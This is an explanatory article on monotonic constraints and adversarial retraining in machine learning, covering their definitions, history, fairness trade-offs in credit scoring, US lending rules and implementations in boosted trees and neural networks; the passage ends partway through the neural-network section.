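# Monotonic constraints and adversarial retraining: how they are used to make machine-learning models fairer, safer and more reliable

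## What monotonic constraints and adversarial retraining are

A monotonic constraint is a rule that developers impose on a machine-learning model so that its output can move in only one direction when a chosen input rises. A lender can require, for example, that a higher income never lowers an applicant's score, whatever else the application contains. In adversarial retraining, developers search for inputs on which a model fails, pair them with better answers, and train the model again with those inputs included. Both methods address a weakness of ordinary training, which fits a model to past cases on average and leaves its behaviour on unusual or manipulated inputs largely unconstrained. Monotonic constraints have been used longest in credit scoring, and adversarial retraining in image recognition and computer security.

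### The constraint and its counterexamples

A trained model can be treated as a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, called features, and returns a score $f(x)$. A loan scorer's features might be income, existing debt and years in the current job. Its score might run from 0 to 1, and the lender might approve everyone above a cut-off. Training searches a very large family of functions for one that fits past applications well. This doesn't guarantee that the function will behave sensibly on applications that fall between the past ones or outside their range.

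A monotonic constraint adds such an obligation. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, define it for a chosen set of features $S$. The function is monotonically increasing in $S$ if, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$x_i \le x'_i \ \text{ for all } i \in S, \quad x_k = x'_k \ \text{ for all } k \notin S \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

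If one or more of the chosen features increase and everything else stays fixed, the score must not fall, though it may stay the same. For a feature such as debt, where more should never raise the score, the last inequality is reversed.

The condition "everything else fixed" limits the rule considerably, because the rule applies only when comparing applicants who are identical except in the chosen features. A scorer that is monotonic in income can still rank a high earner with heavy debts below a modest earner with none.

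A monotonicity counterexample is a pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in one constrained feature, with $x_i \le x'_i$ but $f(x) > f(x')$. Checking single-feature pairs is enough to test monotonicity over the whole set $S$, because any increase in several constrained features can be split into single-feature steps, and if no step lowers the score, the full change cannot lower it either. If the constraint is correct, a counterexample shows that at least one of the two scores is wrong, even without ground truth such as whether the applicant would have repaid.

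### Adversarial examples, threat models and the retraining loop

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make the model get it wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition. Given a natural input $x$, a distance measure $D$ and a small limit $\epsilon$, the input $x'$ is an adversarial example if $D(x, x') \le \epsilon$ and the model misclassifies $x'$. For images, $D$ is often the largest change to any one pixel. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the correct answer. The size of the change hardly matters in malware detection, where attackers can rewrite as much of a program as they like as long as it still does its harm.

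The threat model sets the limits on the attacker by stating the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be narrow. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious file to pass as harmless and has no interest in making a harmless file look malicious. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge. White-box attacks assume full knowledge of the model. In black-box attacks, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit queries and read the answers. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. Capabilities are the changes the attacker can make. Carlini and colleagues argue that without these limits a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, since an unlimited attacker could overwrite the model's weights. They also want every defence tested against adaptive attacks,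 which the tester designs with knowledge of that defence.

Research on these methods often uses three measurements. Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on ordinary inputs, robust accuracy is the share of correct answers on inputs under a stated attack, and the attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make the model fail. For detectors of malicious files, researchers usually report both the detection rate (the share of malicious items flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of harmless items flagged).

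In adversarial retraining, developers train a model, search for adversarial examples within the threat model, label them, add them to the training data and train again, for one or more rounds. When the search runs inside every training step, the method is usually called adversarial training. Labelling is difficult because nobody has classified the inputs that the search produces. For small perturbations, developers commonly copy the label of the original input. A monotonicity counterexample has no obvious label, since either score may be wrong. Sivaraman and colleagues average the model's own predictions when the output is a number, and copy the label of the training point from which the search began when the output is a class.

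### One loan scorer, two remedies

Suppose a loan scorer gives an applicant 0.60 at an income of 40,000 and 0.55 at 50,000, with every other feature the same. The two applications form a counterexample pair. If the cut-off for approval is 0.58, an applicant who earns 50,000 can gain approval by declaring 40,000. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) calls this kind of exploit a monotonicity attack. Suppose the scorer also has a second, smaller dip between 60,000 and 70,000 that nobody has noticed.

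One remedy is a monotonic constraint. The developer replaces the model with one whose score cannot fall as income rises, for instance by allowing only non-negative weights on income, and fits it to the same data. Within that constraint, the data still determine the scores. The other remedy is adversarial retraining, in which the developer finds the pair of applications, relabels both and retrains the model with them included. Averaging their scores gives both applications the target (0.60 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.575.

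| Income (all else equal) | Original score | Constrained by construction | Retrained on the pair found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 50,000 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 70,000 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Adversarial retraining and the monotonic constraint both close the gap that the developer knew about, but only the constraint also closes the one the developer didn't know about, because it covers every possible application. The constraint doesn't guarantee that the model is accurate or that it handles features outside the constrained set correctly. If the lender has chosen the wrong relationship to enforce, the constraint applies that mistake to every application.

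Retraining should reduce the kinds of failure that the search covered. In experiments on four public datasets, Sivaraman and colleagues found that retraining on counterexamples cut the number remaining on test data by 62% on average. It sometimes eliminated them, but usually some remained. Another round might have corrected the dip at 70,000, or might have introduced a new one at some untried combination of debt and job tenure.

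The remedies differ more in what they prove than in technique. If the search for violations is a verification, meaning a mathematical check that covers every input in a stated range, then finding no violations guarantees that none exist in that range. Liu and colleagues use this to certify networks of ordinary design. They train with a penalty on falling scores, run the check, and raise the penalty until the network passes.

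### Hard and soft constraints, and where they came from

A penalty alone gives a soft constraint, which training encourages but does not guarantee. A hard constraint holds for every possible input, by construction or by proof. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) sorts the research into these two categories. Hard constraints are the older approach. Sivaraman and colleagues trace them to Norman Archer and Shouhong Wang, who built a monotonic network in 1993 by keeping its weights positive. Two papers from the California Institute of Technology covered both approaches later that decade.

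*Monotonicity Hints* (Sill and Abu-Mostafa, 1996), the earlier of the two papers, used a soft constraint. It generated pairs of inputs that differed in one feature and added a penalty to the training objective whenever their scores came out in the wrong order. The penalty was the squared difference between the scores, so the invented loan scorer would incur (0.60 − 0.55)² = 0.0025 for its first pair, and nothing once the order was right. The method was tested on predicting default from 666 credit-card applications. Averaged over 200 random splits of the data, test error fell from 24.6% for a plain network to 21.8% with the hints. Stopping the plain network's training early achieved part of that gain, lowering its error to 23.4%. With the hints, the average penalty on new pairs dropped from 0.005115 to 0.000020, so some pairs were still scored in the wrong order.

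The meanings of the features in that experiment were confidential, so Sill and Abu-Mostafa assumed that they were quantities like salary and debt, and took the direction of each constraint from the signs of the coefficients in a linear model fitted to the training data. Part of the "prior knowledge" about monotonicity that they were testing therefore came from the data itself.

Sill followed with a hard constraint in *Monotonic Networks*. He restricted the signs of the network's weights and combined its units only through maximum and minimum operations, which guaranteed that the network would be monotonic. It predicted corporate bond ratings better than a linear model or standard networks did. Work on both approaches continues. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) describes the same two approaches and cites a credit bureau's 2024 patent on weight-constrained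 monotonic networks for credit-risk indicators.

### Where adversarial training came from

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST traces early instances to 1988, and to work in 2004 that showed how to evade the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups, one around Christian Szegedy and one around Battista Biggio, independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool a model. They followed the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. Szegedy's group coined the term "adversarial examples" and also tried training on them, but finding each example required an optimisation that took a lot of computation.

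Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced a fast way to find adversarial examples. They argued that models are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a linear model has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, and an attacker shifts every input by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction hurts most. The output then moves by $\epsilon m n$. With a shift of 0.01, an average weight of 0.1 and 1,000 inputs, the output moves by 1, even though each individual change is too small to notice. Their method therefore computes the gradient once, keeps only its sign for each input, and moves every input by $\epsilon$ in that direction in a single step.

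This step takes so little computation that it can be run during training. On images of handwritten digits, adversarial training cut one type of network's error rate under this attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2% in one variant and 90.4% in another, so the gain came from searching for hard inputs, not merely from seeing disturbed ones. However, the test used the same attack as the training, and the retrained network's average confidence was still 81.4% when it was wrong.

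### Local and global properties

Robustness to small changes is a local property that concerns the neighbourhood of particular data points, while monotonicity is global because it concerns every pair of inputs in the range, however far apart. Incomes of 20,000 and 90,000 can form a counterexample pair even if the score never dips near any real applicant.

This makes violations easy to miss. Liu and colleagues trained a network with a monotonicity penalty on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal reoffending risk, constraining four of its thirteen features. They plotted the score for one person's record against each of the four in turn, and all four plots looked correct. But the network gave a higher score to a version of the record in which the constrained features were lower in combination. By the one-step-at-a-time argument, the score must fall at some point as the features are raised one by one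 from that version back to the original, but the four plots did not cover that step.

### Two kinds of fairness and a different "adversary"

People who call a monotonic model fairer usually mean individual fairness, which concerns how a model treats one person relative to comparable people. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) states the principle that any two individuals who are similar with respect to the task should be classified similarly. Group fairness compares statistics between groups. Its simplest form, demographic parity, requires equal approval rates. Equality of odds requires equal rates among people with the same true outcome, such as those who would repay.

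Neither individual fairness nor group fairness guarantees the other. A scorer could subtract 0.10 from the score of every member of one ethnic group and still be monotonic in income. A lender could approve 30% of each group but choose carefully in one and at random in the other, which would satisfy parity but treat many individuals unfairly.

Adversarial debiasing, a technique for group fairness, is easily confused with adversarial retraining because of its name. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) introduced the general form of the technique. The adversary is a second neural network that is trained to predict a protected attribute, such as gender, from the first network's prediction. Training adjusts the first network to predict well while making the attribute harder for the second network to predict. The procedure aims at demographic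 parity if the second network receives only the first network's prediction, and at equality of odds if it also receives the true outcome.

This procedure does not search for inputs on which the model fails or add altered inputs to the training data. It also does not guarantee monotonicity, because a scorer could keep the second network from doing better than chance and still give 0.60 at 40,000 and 0.55 at 50,000. The literature does not use the names consistently. Zhang and colleagues call earlier work with competing networks "adversarial training", and Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, implements their method under a third name, *Adversarial Mitigation*.

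## Choosing which relationships a fair model must respect

To impose a monotonic constraint, developers must decide which features it covers and which way each one may move the score. Their reason may be factual. For example, a lender may believe that heavier debt makes default more likely, and constrain the model so that it can't learn the opposite from sparse or noisy data. The reason may also be moral, as when a lender holds that nobody should lose points for paying a bill early. Lenders can check the belief about debt against past defaults, but that data can't show how they ought to treat people who pay early. Security researchers also consider whether an attacker could easily change the feature.

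Credit modellers mostly choose constraints on factual grounds. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, chose constraints for models of default risk by combining economic reasoning with earlier credit research, and checked each direction against the training data. Koklev also checked how the data coded each feature, because a feature such as repayment status has a usable direction only if higher codes stand for longer delays. Koklev left features unconstrained if the evidence was mixed or if they were unordered categories, such as the purpose of a loan. Across five public datasets, the number of constrained features ranged from 3 of 8 for loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender, to 41 of 64 for the accounts of Polish companies.

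### Two ethical rules and what they cost

In *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, Wang and Gupta (2020) propose two moral rules, "do not penalize good attributes" and "favor the less fortunate". Under the first, a job applicant's score can't fall as years of experience rise. Under the second, a poor school's funding request can't score below an otherwise identical request from a rich school. Both rules are deontological, meaning that they govern how a model may treat a person. Most fairness research is consequentialist and judges a model by its results, such as approval rates across groups.

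Wang and Gupta's main example uses records of 27,234 US law students. The models predict whether a student will pass the bar exam from undergraduate grade point average (GPA) and score on the law school admission test (LSAT), and they ask what would happen if a school used the predictions to admit people. At an LSAT score of 15, an ordinary neural network gave a student with a GPA of 2.7 a higher chance of passing than one with 3.5. At a GPA of 2.5, it gave a student with an LSAT score of 10 a higher chance than one with 15. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, made the same kind of mistake. So did a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature. Some combinations of GPA and LSAT score were rare among the 19,064 students in the training set, and the models probably fitted noise there.

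Wang and Gupta then trained the additive model again with both features constrained, which ruled out such reversals. Its test accuracy was 94.97%, against 94.89% without the constraints. However, 94.86% of the students passed the bar, so a model that predicted "pass" for everyone would have done about as well. The example shows that ordinary models break the rule, but it provides little evidence about how enforcing the rule affects accuracy.

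A second experiment, on 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card customers, shows more clearly how constraints can reduce accuracy. Only 122 training examples involved payments three or more months overdue. An unconstrained additive model fit the noise in them and predicted less risk for customers five or six months behind than for those two or three months behind. In a model with two features, constraining repayment status changed test accuracy from 81.55% to 81.60%. With all 24 features, constraining six of them lowered accuracy from 82.02% to 80.86%.

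Wang and Gupta attribute that fall to chance because training accuracy barely moved, but this is doubtful. The fall amounts to about 70 extra mistakes among 6,000 test customers, which is a lot for two models that should agree on most of them. Koklev later found that constraints lowered AUC on the same dataset with each of three gradient-boosting libraries. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. He also compared Brier scores, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, where lower is better.

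| Dataset | Training examples | Features constrained | Relative loss in AUC | Relative rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% |

The figures are averages over the three libraries. Koklev concludes that constraints reduce predictive performance by almost nothing on large datasets and by the most on smaller ones with many constrained features. But five datasets are too few to separate the effect of dataset size from that of the number of constrained features. German Credit is by far the smallest dataset, but it had only four constrained features and showed no statistically detectable loss of performance.

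### What a rule about individuals does for groups

Wang and Gupta prove that a model that never scores a poor applicant below an otherwise identical rich one can still give poor applicants lower scores on average. The rule therefore doesn't guarantee what they call one-sided statistical parity, the group-level goal that poor applicants do at least as well on average as rich ones.

Suppose a college scores applicants on family wealth and on whether they do many or few extracurricular activities. Among applicants with few activities, poor ones score 0.30 and rich ones 0.20; among those with many, poor ones score 0.90 and rich ones 0.80. Poor applicants score higher than rich ones at both activity levels. But if 90% of rich applicants and only 20% of poor ones do many activities, the average score is 0.74 for the rich and 0.42 for the poor. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that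 holds within every subgroup reverses when the subgroups are combined.

Wang and Gupta derive a limit on how large the reversal can be. Let $Z$ be the feature that the rule concerns, with $j$ standing for rich and $k$ for poor, and let $X$ be all the other features. If scores are never negative and $f(x,j) \le f(x,k)$ for every $x$, then

$$E[f(X,Z)\mid Z=j] \;\le\; C\,E[f(X,Z)\mid Z=k],$$

where $C$ is the largest ratio between how common any combination of other features is among the rich and how common it is among the poor. The proof takes two steps. Giving every rich applicant the score of an identical poor one can only raise the rich average. Reweighting those scores to match the mix of poor applicants then changes the average by a factor of at most $C$. If the two groups have the same mix of other features, $C$ is 1 and one-sided parity follows. In the college example $C$ is 0.9/0.2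 = 4.5, so the bound only rules out a rich average above 1.89, which is no restriction on a score that stops at 1. The guarantee is therefore weakest where the groups differ most.

They derive a similar bound for equal opportunity, which compares approval rates only among people who would go on to succeed. Write $\hat Y = 1$ for approval and $Y = 1$ for true success. For a monotonic classifier,

$$\frac{P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,Z=j)}{P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,Z=k)} \le \inf_x \frac{c_j(x)}{c_k(x)}, \qquad c_z(x)=\frac{p(x\mid Z=z)\,P(Y=1\mid \hat Y=1,Z=z)}{p(x\mid \hat Y=1,Z=z)\,P(Y=1\mid Z=z)}.$$

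By Bayes' theorem, a group's approval rate among its future successes equals $c_z(x)$ times its approval rate at any one combination $x$. Monotonicity orders the groups' approval rates at $x$, so the ratio of their $c$ terms bounds the ratio of their approval rates among future successes. The $c$ terms depend on whom the model approves, so a developer can't calculate this bound until the model exists.

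Imposing a monotonic constraint can widen the gap between some groups. Wang and Gupta studied projection, which replaces a model with the nearest monotonic function. They proved that projection can't increase the gap between the two extreme groups, such as the richest and the poorest, but with more than two groups it can widen the gap between other pairs of groups. In their counterexample, which has four poverty levels, the average score of one middle level was 0.85 higher than that of the next poorer level before projection and 1.2 higher after it. The gap grew because projection raised the scores of students who had failed the bar exam, and they made up 90% of the better-off level but 10% of the poorer one. The proof doesn't cover models that developers train under the constraint from the start.

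Constraints narrowed the gaps between poverty levels in an experiment by Wang and Gupta, who trained models on 619,327 funding requests from US teachers on DonorsChoose.org to predict which ones the site would class as "exciting". An unconstrained model with two features scored some poorer schools below richer ones, and requests that reached more than 100 students below those that reached 30 to 100. Constraining both features cut the largest parity gap between poverty levels from 0.70 to 0.02 percentage points, and the largest equal-opportunity gap from 0.71 to 0.04. With 28 features and the same two constraints, the parity gap fell from 0.75 to 0.26 points and the equal-opportunity gap only from 0.40 to 0.33. Wang and Gupta think the extra features weakened the effect by making the groups' profiles differ more. Predictive performance hardly changed. All of these gaps were below one percentage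 point even without the constraints, so the experiment doesn't show how constraints would affect a large gap.

### When group fairness punishes better applicants

Developers often reduce group gaps by adding a penalty to training, but this can create the reversals that a monotonic constraint prevents. Cole and Williamson (2019), in *Avoiding Resentment Via Monotonic Fairness*, demonstrate this with an invented admissions problem in which later performance rises steadily with a single attribute. The majority group makes up 60% of applicants and its values spread more widely, so it has most of the very high values. A classifier trained without regard to fairness gave the majority 2.58 times the minority's odds of acceptance. A penalty on unequal acceptance rates reduced this ratio to 1.13, but the classifier did this by scoring everyone with a value between 0.9 and 4.0 below applicants at 0.9.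 Adding a monotonic constraint removed the reversal and gave an odds ratio of 1.11. The constrained classifier made acceptance less certain for applicants with the highest values and lowered the value at which applicants began to have a chance.

Cole and Williamson describe the harm as resentment. An applicant has grounds for class resentment if belonging to another demographic group would have raised their score, and for score resentment if worse qualifications would have raised it. They call a model monotonically fair if it gives nobody grounds for either complaint. To achieve this, they leave the protected attribute out of the model's inputs and apply a monotonic constraint to every feature for which more is plainly better. The rule of favouring the less fortunate, by contrast, requires including the disadvantage as an input.

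The experiments used law-school, COMPAS and German credit data, with each type of model trained 100 times using different weights on group fairness. For the same gap between groups, the monotonic network was usually as accurate as the alternatives or slightly less so. In the law-school data, women tended to have higher GPAs and lower LSAT scores than men. When the weight on group fairness was high, an unconstrained network favoured lower LSAT scores among applicants with high GPAs, so some applicants could have improved their chances by doing worse on the test.

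Cole and Williamson chose the directions by intuition. In the German data they constrained 7 of 58 attributes, reasoning, for example, that nobody should lose points for having more savings or gain points for borrowing more. They suggest developers could instead ask a panel of fair-minded experts which of two people should receive the better outcome, and train the model to agree with the answers.

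### Ranking one feature against another

Some judgements about fairness concern the relative weight of two features. Most people would agree that a payment missed last month should count at least as heavily as one missed five years ago, but a model can be monotonic in both features and still give the older one more weight. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, therefore distinguish three requirements. In their credit examples, the output $f$ is the risk of default, so a higher value is worse for the applicant.

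- **Individual monotonicity** is the constraint defined earlier, applied to a feature on its own. One more missed payment never lowers the predicted risk.
- **Weak pairwise monotonicity** compares two features that currently have equal values. If an applicant has missed two payments in the past two years and two before that, another recent one must raise the risk at least as much as another old one.
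- **Strong pairwise monotonicity** makes the comparison at any values. Whatever the applicant's record, one more payment over 90 days late must raise the risk at least as much as one more that is 60 to 89 days late.

In symbols, with $x_\beta$ as the weightier feature, $x_\gamma$ as the lighter one and $x_\neg$ as everything else, both pairwise versions require

$$f(x_\beta,\; x_\gamma + c,\; x_\neg) \;\le\; f(x_\beta + c,\; x_\gamma,\; x_\neg) \quad \text{for every } c > 0.$$

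The weak version applies this only where $x_\beta = x_\gamma$. Without that condition, recent and old missed payments would be hard to compare, because a sixth recent one may give a lender less information than a first old one.

Chen and Ye tested these requirements on the Give Me Some Credit data. An unconstrained additive model sometimes gave payments 30 to 59 days late more weight than payments 60 to 89 days late. Individual and weak pairwise constraints left some problems. With them, an applicant with one late payment in each of the three lateness bands had a risk contribution of 3.9, which fell to 3.4 if the 30-to-59-day payment became 60 to 89 days late. The applicant could therefore improve their credit score by paying later. With the strong constraint, the same change correctly raised the risk contribution from 3.1 to 3.2.

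They also required a past felony to raise predicted reoffending on COMPAS at least as much as a past misdemeanour. They give no overall violation rate, but violations can be counted from their published scores for records with up to three offences of each kind. Nine of these records leave room to add either a felony or a misdemeanour. The unconstrained additive model gave a higher score for adding the misdemeanour in six of the nine, the model with individual and weak constraints did so in three, and the model with the strong constraint did so in none. These figures count possible records, not the people affected.

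The error rate barely changed between the unconstrained additive model and the strongly constrained one, going from 6.6% to 6.5% on the credit data and from 34.1% to 34.3% on COMPAS. The constraints are soft, however, because Chen and Ye enforced them only through penalties at a grid of points.

### What US lending law requires

Writers on credit scoring often cite regulation as a reason to use monotonic models. The main US rules are in Regulation B, through which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its provisions on scoring and on reasons for denial don't require a score to be monotonic in income, debt or any other financial feature.

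The closest they come is a rule about age. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* allows a statistically sound scoring system to use an applicant's age, but requires it to give applicants aged 62 or over at least as many points for age as the most favoured younger group. A score that never falls with age would comply, but so would one that awards 10 points to people in their twenties, 25 to people in their thirties, 15 from 40 to 61 and 25 from 62, even though its points fall at 40.

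Lenders must also give reasons when they refuse credit. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender scored, but the lender "need not describe how or why" a factor hurt the applicant. A notice may cite "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Nothing in that commentary would stop a lender from citing "income" when a model had lowered someone's score for earning more. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* makes the practical argument that monotonicity keeps such explanations coherent, since a borrower who reduces their debt can't lose points for it. Koklev likewise treats the European Union's duty to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" as an incentive to use interpretable models.

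Regulation B also limits how far a lender can favour the less fortunate. Unless another law permits it, a lender may not consider race or sex, even to help a disadvantaged group, and must judge married and unmarried applicants by the same standards. Wang and Gupta's two-feature credit model was monotonic in repayment, but a US lender could not have adopted it because its other input was marital status.

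A change to US lending rules on gaps between groups took effect on July 21, 2026. Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues had written in *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification* (2024) that the CFPB required lenders to search for less discriminatory models. The amended section contains no such duty, and it states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) does not provide for an "effects test", under which a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, dates the earlier wording on that test to 1977. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act.

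Two organisations challenged the rule in a federal court in Massachusetts on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). States can also set their own rules. New Jersey has a new rule on unequal effects, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). A lender with a monotonic model and a large racial gap in approvals therefore can't assume it is safe from legal challenge.

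### How the choice goes wrong

Some relationships change direction. Very low and very high blood pressure can both be dangerous, so the true risk is U-shaped. Suppose equal numbers of patients have low, normal and high pressure, with true risks of 30%, 10% and 30%. The closest model in which risk never falls as pressure rises predicts 20%, 20% and 30%. It understates the risk for patients with low pressure and overstates it for those with normal pressure, and more data won't correct either error.

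It can be hard to tell whether a constraint corrects a model's mistake or overrides a real pattern in the data. On records of 299 heart-failure patients, Chen and Ye found that an unconstrained model treated high blood pressure and diabetes as good for survival, and smoking as worse than either. They regarded this as a fault and required the model to treat both conditions as harmful, and at least as harmful as smoking. The error rate fell from 18.9% to 17.6%, a difference of at most four patients. But in people whose hearts are already failing, low blood pressure is often a sign of severe disease, so patients with high blood pressure may really have done better. Their COMPAS constraint has a similar weakness, because a felony is more serious than a misdemeanour but doesn't necessarily predict reoffending more strongly.

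Defenders of constraints have practical answers to this. Koklev's procedure leaves doubtful features unconstrained, as Cole and Williamson did with age on COMPAS. Developers can also transform a feature before constraining it, for example by replacing blood pressure with its distance from the healthy range.

A reversal can also reflect a missing feature. Wang and Gupta imagine a large university that gives every student a GPA of 2.7. Its graduates might pass the bar more often than students from elsewhere with a 3.5, and a model without information about the university would correctly learn to predict a higher pass rate for a 2.7 than for a 3.5. A constraint on GPA removes the reversal but also discards what the model had learned about those graduates. Adding the university as a feature would let the model compare students within each university.

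A drop in accuracy does not reliably show that a constraint is wrong. Koklev suggests that the large drop on the Polish data may come from constraints that conflict with the true relationships. But Wang and Gupta point out that a morally justified constraint can also reduce test accuracy if the data reflect past discrimination. In their example of a model that scores CVs, human reviewers had marked down older candidates, so a model that did not reproduce this bias would look less accurate when tested on their decisions. To interpret lower accuracy, developers therefore need to know whether they adopted the constraint as a factual claim or as a moral principle.

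The problem is harder when a constrained feature is a proxy for a protected group. Cole and Williamson note that schools in wealthy, mostly white US neighbourhoods have more resources and produce better school results, which don't necessarily carry over to university. If a model must never score an applicant lower for having better results, it can't mark down that advantage when everything else is equal. Leaving race out of the model doesn't solve this, because other features can reveal an applicant's race.

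Leaving out race and gender can also distort risk estimates. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a financial technology lender, found that using both would remove group differences in loan pricing that true creditworthiness didn't explain. It would also lower approval rates by 3 percentage points for Black borrowers and raise them by 1.5 points for women. US law forbids this correction, and people who want equal approval rates would object to some of these changes.

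Wang and Gupta accept that stand-in features are a problem for their method, and reply that statistical fairness measures suffer from it too. They regard constraints as one tool among several. Pangia and colleagues combine a constraint with a separate treatment of such features. They divide each feature into ranges, or bins, and calculate its information value,

$$IV = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

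where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of defaulters and non-defaulters who fall into bin $i$. They then calculate the same quantity for the protected group and everyone else, and merge bins so that the feature still separates defaulters but reveals less about group membership. A lender might keep fine bins for the ratio of debt to income and merge those for mortgage size. The merging has a price of its own, because two applicants in the same bin receive the same score for that feature even if the difference between them would have helped to predict repayment.

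## Building a monotonic constraint into a model

After choosing the features and directions, developers need a model that can't break the rule for any input. Most methods guarantee this by restricting the functions that training can produce. They differ mainly in which monotonic functions they still allow and in how easily training finds a good one.

### Boosted trees

A decision tree sorts applicants into groups, called leaves, by comparing one feature at a time with a threshold, and gives everyone in a leaf the same value. A gradient-boosted model adds up the values from many such trees. A sum of functions that never decrease also never decreases, so the model is monotonic if every tree is.

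XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used boosting libraries, reject any split on a constrained feature that puts its two sides in the wrong order. This check alone doesn't guarantee that the whole tree is monotonic. Suppose a tree first splits applicants at an income of 50,000 and then splits the lower earners by debt. A third of the lower earners have low debt.

| | Income up to 50,000 | Income above 50,000 |
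|---|---|---|
| After the income split, everyone | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| After the debt split, low debt | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| After the debt split, high debt | 0.10 | 0.60 |

Each split is in the right order, since higher earners score above lower earners on average and applicants with low debt score above those with high debt. But if a low-debt applicant's income rises from 40,000 to 60,000, their score drops from 0.70 to 0.60. Checking one split at a time misses this drop because it never compares individual leaves on opposite sides of the income split.

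The two libraries therefore also bound leaf values, as Koklev describes. After an income split, LightGBM's original method takes the midpoint of the two values, here 0.45. Leaves that later grow on the lower-income side cannot exceed this midpoint, and those on the higher-income side cannot fall below it. The low-debt leaf gets 0.45 instead of 0.70, and the order holds however deep the tree grows.

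Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) showed in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* that the midpoint is stricter than necessary, with an example that uses similar numbers. Suppose the tree has already split the higher earners by debt as well, into 0.50 for high debt and 0.80 for low debt. The faster of their two alternatives caps the lower-income side at the smallest value on the other side, so the lower earners' low-debt leaf can rise to 0.50. The slower one also tracks which leaves an applicant could reach by earning more. A lower earner with low debt could only move to the 0.80 leaf, so the cap is 0.80 and the leaf can take the 0.70 that the data support.

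The faster method takes about as long as LightGBM's original method, and the slower one takes up to twice as long in extreme cases. LightGBM now offers them as its "intermediate" and "advanced" options, according to the guide *Monotonic Constraints in LightGBM*.

Auguste and colleagues also noticed that trees tend to use constrained features too early. The algorithm picks the split that gives the largest immediate improvement in fit, without accounting for the limits that split puts on everything below it. They therefore multiply the improvement from any split on a constrained feature by a factor that depends on the split's depth. At one setting, the factor is 0 for the top two levels of the tree, 0.5 for the third and 0.75 for the fourth. They tested this on census records of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year. With the penalty and looser bounds, the model's loss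 was up to 1% lower than LightGBM's early in training, but the advantage later shrank to about 0.1%.

Developers can constrain a model in XGBoost with a single setting that lists 1, −1 or 0 for each feature. XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints* shows the effect on simulated data in which the outcome rises overall but fluctuates in a wave pattern. The constrained model captures the rise but not the fluctuations, even though they are part of the true relationship. According to the documentation, the library's faster tree-building methods consider few thresholds per feature, so a constraint can eliminate every candidate split and leave the trees too shallow. Allowing more thresholds reduces the problem.

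For tables of numeric features, such as credit records, constrained trees are usually the easiest option. However, their scores jump at the thresholds, which matters where users need a smooth response.

### Neural networks with non-negative weights

Each layer of an ordinary neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes each result through an activation function $\sigma$. With one hidden layer,

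$$f(x) = w^\top \sigma(Wx + b) + c.$$

This function is monotonic if all the weights in $W$ and $w$ are non-negative and $\sigma$ is non-decreasing. Increasing a feature then can't decrease any entry of $Wx + b$, because each entry multiplies the feature by a non-negative weight. The activation and the final weighted sum preserve this property, so the output can't decrease either. The same argument holds for any number of layers, because a composition of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing.

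Developers can also constrain only some of the features. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2022) describes a network whose first layer uses non-negative weights for features that may only raise the score, non-positive weights for those that may only lower it, and weights of any sign for the rest. All later layers need non-negative weights, because the first layer has already mixed the features together.

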